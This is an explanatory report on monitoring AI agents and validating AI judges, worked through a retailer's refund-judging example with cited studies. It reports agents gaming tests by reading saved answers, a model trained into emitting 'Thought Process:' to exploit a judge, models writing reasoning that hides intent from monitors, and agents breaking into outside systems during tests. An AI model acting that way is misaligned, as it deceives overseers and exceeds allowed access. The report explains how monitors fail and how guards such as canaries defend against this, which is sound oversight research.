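A judge can get worse even when nobody has changed it, because an updated agent may give it weaker evidence. An AI monitor typically reviews an agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent uses to plan them, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In December 2026, AISI reported that pre-release tests showed many of the properties that help monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than it had anticipated (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

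A model's written reasoning may become less useful to monitors as models improve. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, and also better at controlling what it writes when it does. This could weaken monitoring considerably, because in a METR study that the paper cites, access to an agent's reasoning raised monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%. Developers can also make written reasoning less reliable by accident. Anthropic reported that, because of a technical error, rewards in 8% of training episodes depended partly on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Such training can teach a model to write reasoning that earns rewards instead of reasoning that reflects how it reached its answer.

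The retailer can't detect this problem with its fixed labelled set, because the set contains the old agent's reasoning. After each update, the retailer could remove the refund policy from a test copy of the new agent, let it make bad refunds, and run the judge on the records with and without the agent's reasoning. If the reasoning helps the judge much less than it did with the old agent, the judge has to rely more on other evidence. A judge that already works from the order, the refund record and the policy would be less affected.

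### Outside review

A company that tests its own judge chooses the test cases and decides what to publish. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, propose that leading AI developers host *embedded assessments*, in which independent evaluators get access to internal systems, staff and documents much as employees do. The proposal covers how developers monitor the agents they use internally, but the same questions apply to the retailer:

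| Subject | What assessors could inspect | What they might ask the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of traffic that is monitored, and the rules that assign it to stronger or weaker monitors | Does the judge read every refund conversation, including those that a second agent finishes? |
| Accuracy | Live monitors, samples of flagged cases, and the evidence behind reported error rates | Do the published sensitivity and specificity hold up on new cases? |
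| Escalation and review | Queues, filters that discard flags, and records of past incidents | How many flags did an analyst read, and how soon? |

Outsiders should check how much activity is monitored, because a high overall figure can hide a serious gap. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but its reasoning monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Outside investigators who later examined that incident estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

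The steps after a flag also get too little testing. Anthropic has acknowledged that it hasn't extensively evaluated the summaries and human review that follow its monitors' flags. It also sometimes updates its filters without measuring how many real problems the new ones discard.

The evidence that embedded assessments work comes mainly from two short pilots. In the first, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, including a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored. METR doesn't report testing how Anthropic handled the flags. Monitoring systems change constantly, so such findings soon go out of date. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The evaluators would control the text, and developers could remove only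 sensitive information. They also raise the possibility of letting developers withdraw before publication. That might persuade more developers to take part, but it would also let them hide the worst results.

Some people who use AI auditing tools want the tools scrutinized too. For *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), Park, Barreto and colleagues interviewed four practitioners about a system in which AI agents suggest attacks on a shopping assistant, flag apparent failures and draft reports. The practitioners asked when the attack strategies were last updated and whether they reflected current techniques. One worried that AI-written attacks "converge upon averages", and some warned that a model auditing another model may reproduce its own blind spots.

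Four people are a small sample, but the paper's experiment with 71 human auditors gives good reason for their concern. The auditors reported that 4.0% of their attacks succeeded when they worked alone and 14.2% with the agents' help. One agent also suggested which responses were failures, and the auditors chose the same type of failure as the agent in 264 of the 275 responses it flagged. The success rate could therefore be higher because the attacks were better, because the auditors were more willing to call a response a failure, or both. Park and colleagues recommend recording the versions of the auditing agents and their prompts, testing them regularly, and saving each successful attack so that auditors can repeat it after a fix.

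## Deciding which method to use for which question

If a model that audits another model can reproduce its blind spots, perhaps audits should not use AI judges at all. The argument for that view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A check adds assurance only so far as its errors are independent of those of the model or judge it checks.
2. People can learn a judge's error rates only from labels that the judge did not produce.
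3. Those rates shift when either the judge or the monitored model changes.
4. A chain of AI checks must therefore end in evidence that no AI judged.

If the retailer measures its refund judge against a second judge's verdicts, it also needs the second judge's error rates. Measuring those against a third judge repeats the problem. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls this *trust recursion* and argues that the chain has to end with something other than a model, such as a measurement or the result of running a program.

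The first premise is nearly right. Yin groups a second language model's answer with a model's check of itself, because both may err for the same reasons. But models' errors overlap only in part, so a second judge usually catches something. Its value depends on how often it is right when the first judge is wrong, and correlation isn't quite the right measure of that. Suppose one judge misses 10% of bad refunds and a better one misses only 2%, all of which the weaker judge also missed. Their misses have a correlation of 0.43, yet the better judge catches 80% of what the weaker one missed.

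The second premise holds because a judge can be consistent without being right. As *Who judges the judges?* (2026) points out, a judge that passes everything is "perfectly reliable and entirely invalid". In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked 60 physics essays in much the same order each time it marked them (a correlation of about 0.85), but its ranking had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the human one. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges by making small edits to texts. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when the meaning stayed the same, but only 0.319 for changing it when the meaning changed. They largely missed edits that stated a claim more firmly, which could include changing "may" to "will" in "you may get a refund".

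The third premise has support beyond the sudden drop in MagicSchool's pass rate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic graders that developers use to train models. One AI grader rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot.

### What the premises support

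The premises imply that people should check every AI judge against independent evidence, such as company records or human labels on a random sample. They don't rule out using AI judges in audits, because a judge with known error rates can still be useful. Analysts who read the flags from the retailer's judge find about 80 times as many serious failures per hour as analysts who read at random, and a person confirms each failure.

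The strong conclusion holds for one figure, the judge's own accuracy. If a vendor says its judge catches 95% of failures, but another model decided what counted as a failure, the retailer knows only that the two models agree.

An unanchored check can also work well in practice. Yin tested NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia software in which one language model screens another's inputs and outputs. The input check stopped all 30 attempts at each of two kinds of attack, while the output check stopped none. By the rule of three, the input check's true failure rate on these attacks could still be as high as about 10%, and the result is not evidence of how it handles other kinds.

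### Four objections

Most failures of meaning have no exact check, but software can detect more of them than one might expect. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write three short programs for each search topic. The programs graded how relevant each document was without using a model again. For a query about when the Salvation Army was founded, a program checks whether a passage names the organisation, gives a founding year and is mainly about that question.

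On three of seven collections, the programs agreed with human assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. The researchers had developed the method on two of those three. Writing the programs cost $0.17 to $0.49 per topic, and running them on more documents costs almost nothing. The model wrote the years 1865 and 1878 into the Salvation Army program. A wrong year would have affected every grade, but a person could have found the error by reading the code.

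The retailer has one refund policy to compare with thousands of conversations, so a similar program might apply many of the policy's conditions. It would still handle tone or an ambiguous promise poorly. The weak conclusion requires only that people label a sample of those cases, without writing a rule for them.

*Fixed rules can misgrade answers.* In a comparison Gupta and Joshi report on a set of mathematics problems, a fixed-rule grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an AI grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Rules do worse on code, where for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from one benchmark, researchers found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests.

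Rules also can't detect what is missing. In one of Yin's examples, an agent gave 2 as the answer to a problem whose answers were 0 and 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirmed that 2 was correct but could not reveal the missing 0. Similarly, checking every refund the retailer made won't reveal refunds it owed but never made. People therefore have to read some conversations that passed every rule. The many fabrications that got past the Ancestor citation checker also suggest this need.

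The most serious objection to relying on human labels is that people make mistakes and share biases. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers there than in a session where half the cases had cancer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most a tenth of images. Of seven remedies tried in one series, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

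Reviewers who see a judge's verdict may also leave its mistakes uncorrected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

The retailer can measure such errors by planting known failures and having two people read the same conversations independently. If people and model judges both believe a confident but false "I've issued your refund", only the payment record will show the mistake. That is a good reason to prefer records to human labels where records exist, but not to replace human labels with another model's.

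People can measure common failures by reading a random sample of conversations. The sample's precision depends on how many conversations they read, and hardly at all on how many there are. A sample of 1,500 with no failures puts an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate, whether the retailer has 100,000 conversations or ten million. At the retailer's scale, finding most of the rare failures requires a judge, because people can't read all the conversations. The investigators from METR and Redwood similarly needed AI analysts to get through their transcripts.

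*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which rely mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a test of two systems with almost the same accuracy. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Reviewing 29.6% of the retailer's conversations would take reviewers 987 hours a day.

### When a judge's score steers the agent

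A judge's errors do more damage when developers use its scores to improve the agent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such a system. One model rewrites an agent's instructions, the agent repeats a set of tests, and the system keeps changes that don't lower the score. The ten test suites had between 9 and 100 cases each. Nine covered contracts and compliance, and one covered code quality.

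Wahi counts eleven kinds of evaluation failure, although the catalogue lists twelve. Four concern the judge:

- It was too lenient. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that would run out of memory and crash, while a human expert gave it 1.
- It confused trivial and serious faults. It failed an agent for flagging a forbidden 36-month contract term instead of a stray semicolon.
- It rejected a correct explanation because a standard phrase was missing.
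- It gave a score first and then wrote reasons to justify it.

Asking for the reasons first raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 23 of 54 code repositories (42.6%) to 28 (51.9%). Agreement with the original prompt was already 25, so the improvement could partly be luck.

Several of the other failures came from ordinary software or bad labels. In one case, the rewriting model replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring software could no longer read the judge's replies and silently recorded a 3 for everything. Since 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt. In another case, a data bug had marked a bad contract as good, so the system deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's instructions. Agents also found saved answers in their working folders and scored 47 out of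 47. Without access to those files, they scored 68.1%.

Wahi responded by making the judge an adviser and adding five guards:

- Agents run without access to files that might contain answers.
- The model that proposes a change cannot apply it.
- Fixed rules reject changes that are too large, break the required format or tell the agent to look for files. No AI approval can override them.
- The rewriting model never sees some of the test cases.
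- Test suites include a *canary*, a case that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

Over about 50 rounds, the system rejected or reversed 13 changes. An AI reviewer had approved six of them before a new test run showed a lower pass rate, in one case 33.3% instead of 88.9%. The 13 also include the placeholder prompt, which Wahi says the system had selected before a person noticed. Wahi doesn't report a comparison without the guards, so their overall benefit is unknown.

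All the models came from one family, and most results come from single runs. A model also supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 repositories. In the contract suites, an AI judge decides whether each answer passes, so even the final test run is an audit that depends on a learned model. The system fits the weak conclusion better than the strong one.

Gupta and Joshi's survey shows that the problem isn't limited to one model family. In one study, after a model was trained against an exploitable judge, 94% of its outputs were "Thought Process:". So if the retailer tunes its agent to raise the refund judge's pass rate, it should measure the result with fresh human labels.

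### The four methods compared

AI judges are less repeatable than exact checks, even when the operator fixes the model version and turns off deliberate randomness. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran four judges under those conditions. Between 0.13% and 10% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, and about 40% of verdicts on close calls changed. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) twice had GPT-4.1 compare the same pairs of answers to 500 prompts. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts.

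Outsiders can reproduce a verdict only if the company lets them see enough. For example, an outsider can't repeat even the simplest refund check without the payment records. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) contrasts a few embedded evaluators who have extensive access with a larger group of outside auditors who are more independent but see less.

| | Exact checks | Random human review | Statistical tests for change | AI judges |
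|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they can decide | Whether a stated condition holds in the text or records | Whether a conversation failed, and how common failures are | Whether behaviour has changed | Whether a conversation seems to break a written criterion |
| Typical error | Missing failures that no rule covers | Overlooking rare failures, or sampling none | Missing small changes, or reacting to harmless ones | Missing subtle failures, or raising many false flags |
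| Cost | Almost nothing per check, plus staff time to maintain the rules | About $1.33 per conversation | About $2 to $67 a year for hourly checks of one small model | About $12 to $175 a day for 10,000 refund conversations |
| Delay | Milliseconds | Hours or days | Hours to weeks | Seconds |
| Repeatability | Identical with the same inputs | Good on specific questions, poor on vague ones | Identical on the same data and settings, but new samples vary | Varies by model, and poor on close calls |
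| Can an outsider reproduce the verdict? | Yes, with the rule and the records | Partly, by rereading the same conversations | Yes, with the saved outputs | Only approximately, while the same model is available |

Evidence can be exact but address the wrong question. Yin distinguishes evidence of whether someone authorised an action, whether the action happened and whether it was correct. In the kettle example, the exact checks showed that the agent had permission and that the money moved, but not that the refund was correct.

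### A plan for 200 reviews a day

Suppose the retailer's staff can review 200 conversations a day, which takes one analyst almost seven hours. Exact checks run on all 100,000 conversations and catch 40 of the 100 serious failures, such as promised refunds that don't exist. Staff can correct these from the records without reading the conversations. The judge scores the remaining conversations.

At its very strict threshold, the judge flags 50% of the remaining failures and 0.05% of good conversations. At the strict threshold, it flags 70% and 0.2%. The analyst reads all the flags above the higher threshold, a random selection of those between the two, and 50 random conversations that nothing has flagged:

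| Group | Conversations | Serious failures | Analyst reads | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checks reject | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Judge's highest scores | 80 | 30 | 80 | 30 |
| Judge's next band | 162 | 12 | 70 | 5 |
| Unflagged | 99,718 | 18 | 50 | Almost always 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100 | 200 | 75 |

These figures assume that the exact checks raise no false alarms, the analyst recognises every failure, and the judge catches the same share of the remaining failures as it did of the original 100. The judge may do worse, since the exact checks have already removed some of the clearest failures.

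Over 30 days, the plan finds about 2,260 of the 3,000 serious failures. The retailer can also estimate how many failures the judge flagged in total. The analyst finds 900 in the highest band and about 156 in the next one. Weighting the second figure by the share of that band that the analyst read gives:

900 + 156 × (162 / 70) ≈ 1,260

The margin of error is only about 40, but the number of unflagged failures is far less certain. The analyst reads 1,500 unflagged conversations in the month and has a 76% chance of finding no failures among them. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.2%, or about 200 missed failures a day, when the true number is 18. The retailer could conclude only that the plan finds between 27% and 92% of serious failures. If the analyst overlooks 40% of the failures they read, the upper bound rises to about 330 missed failures a day.

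A month is long enough to find larger problems. If an update made the agent fail in 1% of conversations in a way that neither the rules nor the judge could detect, the random reviews would have a 97% chance of including at least one such failure within a week. The month's 1,500 reviewed conversations would show how often the agent leaves questions unanswered, to within about one percentage point. But if the number of missed serious failures doubled from 18 to 36 a day, the retailer would almost certainly not notice.

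The analyst finds about one serious failure every 111 days through random reviews. Spending that time on the unread flags instead would turn up nearly four more failures a day. The random reviews are still worth keeping because no other part of the plan can reveal a kind of failure that both the rules and the judge miss.

The retailer could take 40 of the 50 random conversations from unflagged refund cases. If 80% of the missed failures are there, the analyst would have about an 82% chance of finding at least one in a month. But with only 300 random reviews of everything else, there could still be up to 900 failures a day outside refunds even if the analyst found none.

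The analyst should read all 200 conversations in random order and give a verdict before seeing the judge's. About one in six would contain a serious failure, compared with one in 5,540 among the unflagged conversations alone. The mammography results suggest that this higher rate would help the analyst stay alert, though reading conversations may differ from searching images.

Pinterest uses a similar combination to measure harmful content. Dobi and colleagues report that the company releases an AI-labelled figure only if it is close enough to the majority verdict of three human reviewers. People then check a random sample of each day's items, and Pinterest periodically retests the AI labeller on updated examples.

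### Which layer should block an action

Exact checks should be able to block an action outright if they use complete and current records. They are fast and repeatable, and they can return the exact problem to the agent. Wahi's rule for conflicts also makes sense. If an exact check finds that a refund would be a duplicate, an AI judge's approval shouldn't release the money.

The refund judge should be able to pause an action until a person decides. At the very strict threshold, it would pause about 80 conversations a day, 50 of them good, and the analyst reads all 80 anyway. A looser threshold would hold up far too many good conversations. The judge needn't pause actions that are easy to undo.

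An alarm from a statistical test should pause the rollout of a new agent version, not individual refunds. When the agent corrects its own work after a flag, Kumar and colleagues recommend checking the correction against something outside the loop between judge and agent. For a refund, that means rechecking the payment record.

### When to drop a judge

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to derive a rule of thumb for judges that estimate failure rates. The squared correlation between the judge's labels and people's labels should be at least 0.4, and a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. Under the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved, each human label is worth at most 1.67 labels when the squared correlation is 0.4, and at most 1.25 when it is 0.2. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that even a modest correlation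 reduces the number of human reviews needed, so a very cheap judge might still be worth using below Arawjo's limits.

The judge of unanswered questions scores 0.39, which is borderline. The judge of serious failures scores only 0.07, so the retailer shouldn't rely on it to estimate how often they occur. It should still use that judge to find failures, because at the retailer's costs the flags are worth reading as long as more than 1.3% are real, and 7.4% are real in the plan's lower band. The retailer should drop the judge if fewer than 1.3% of even its highest-scoring flags are real and neither better evidence nor a clearer rubric helps.

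Some faults justify dropping a judge immediately. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that approved a response containing only a colon, and the retailer can test for this fault in a minute. A judge is also unnecessary once an exact check can answer its question. If every product had a category label, an exact check could handle the kitchen-appliance exception.
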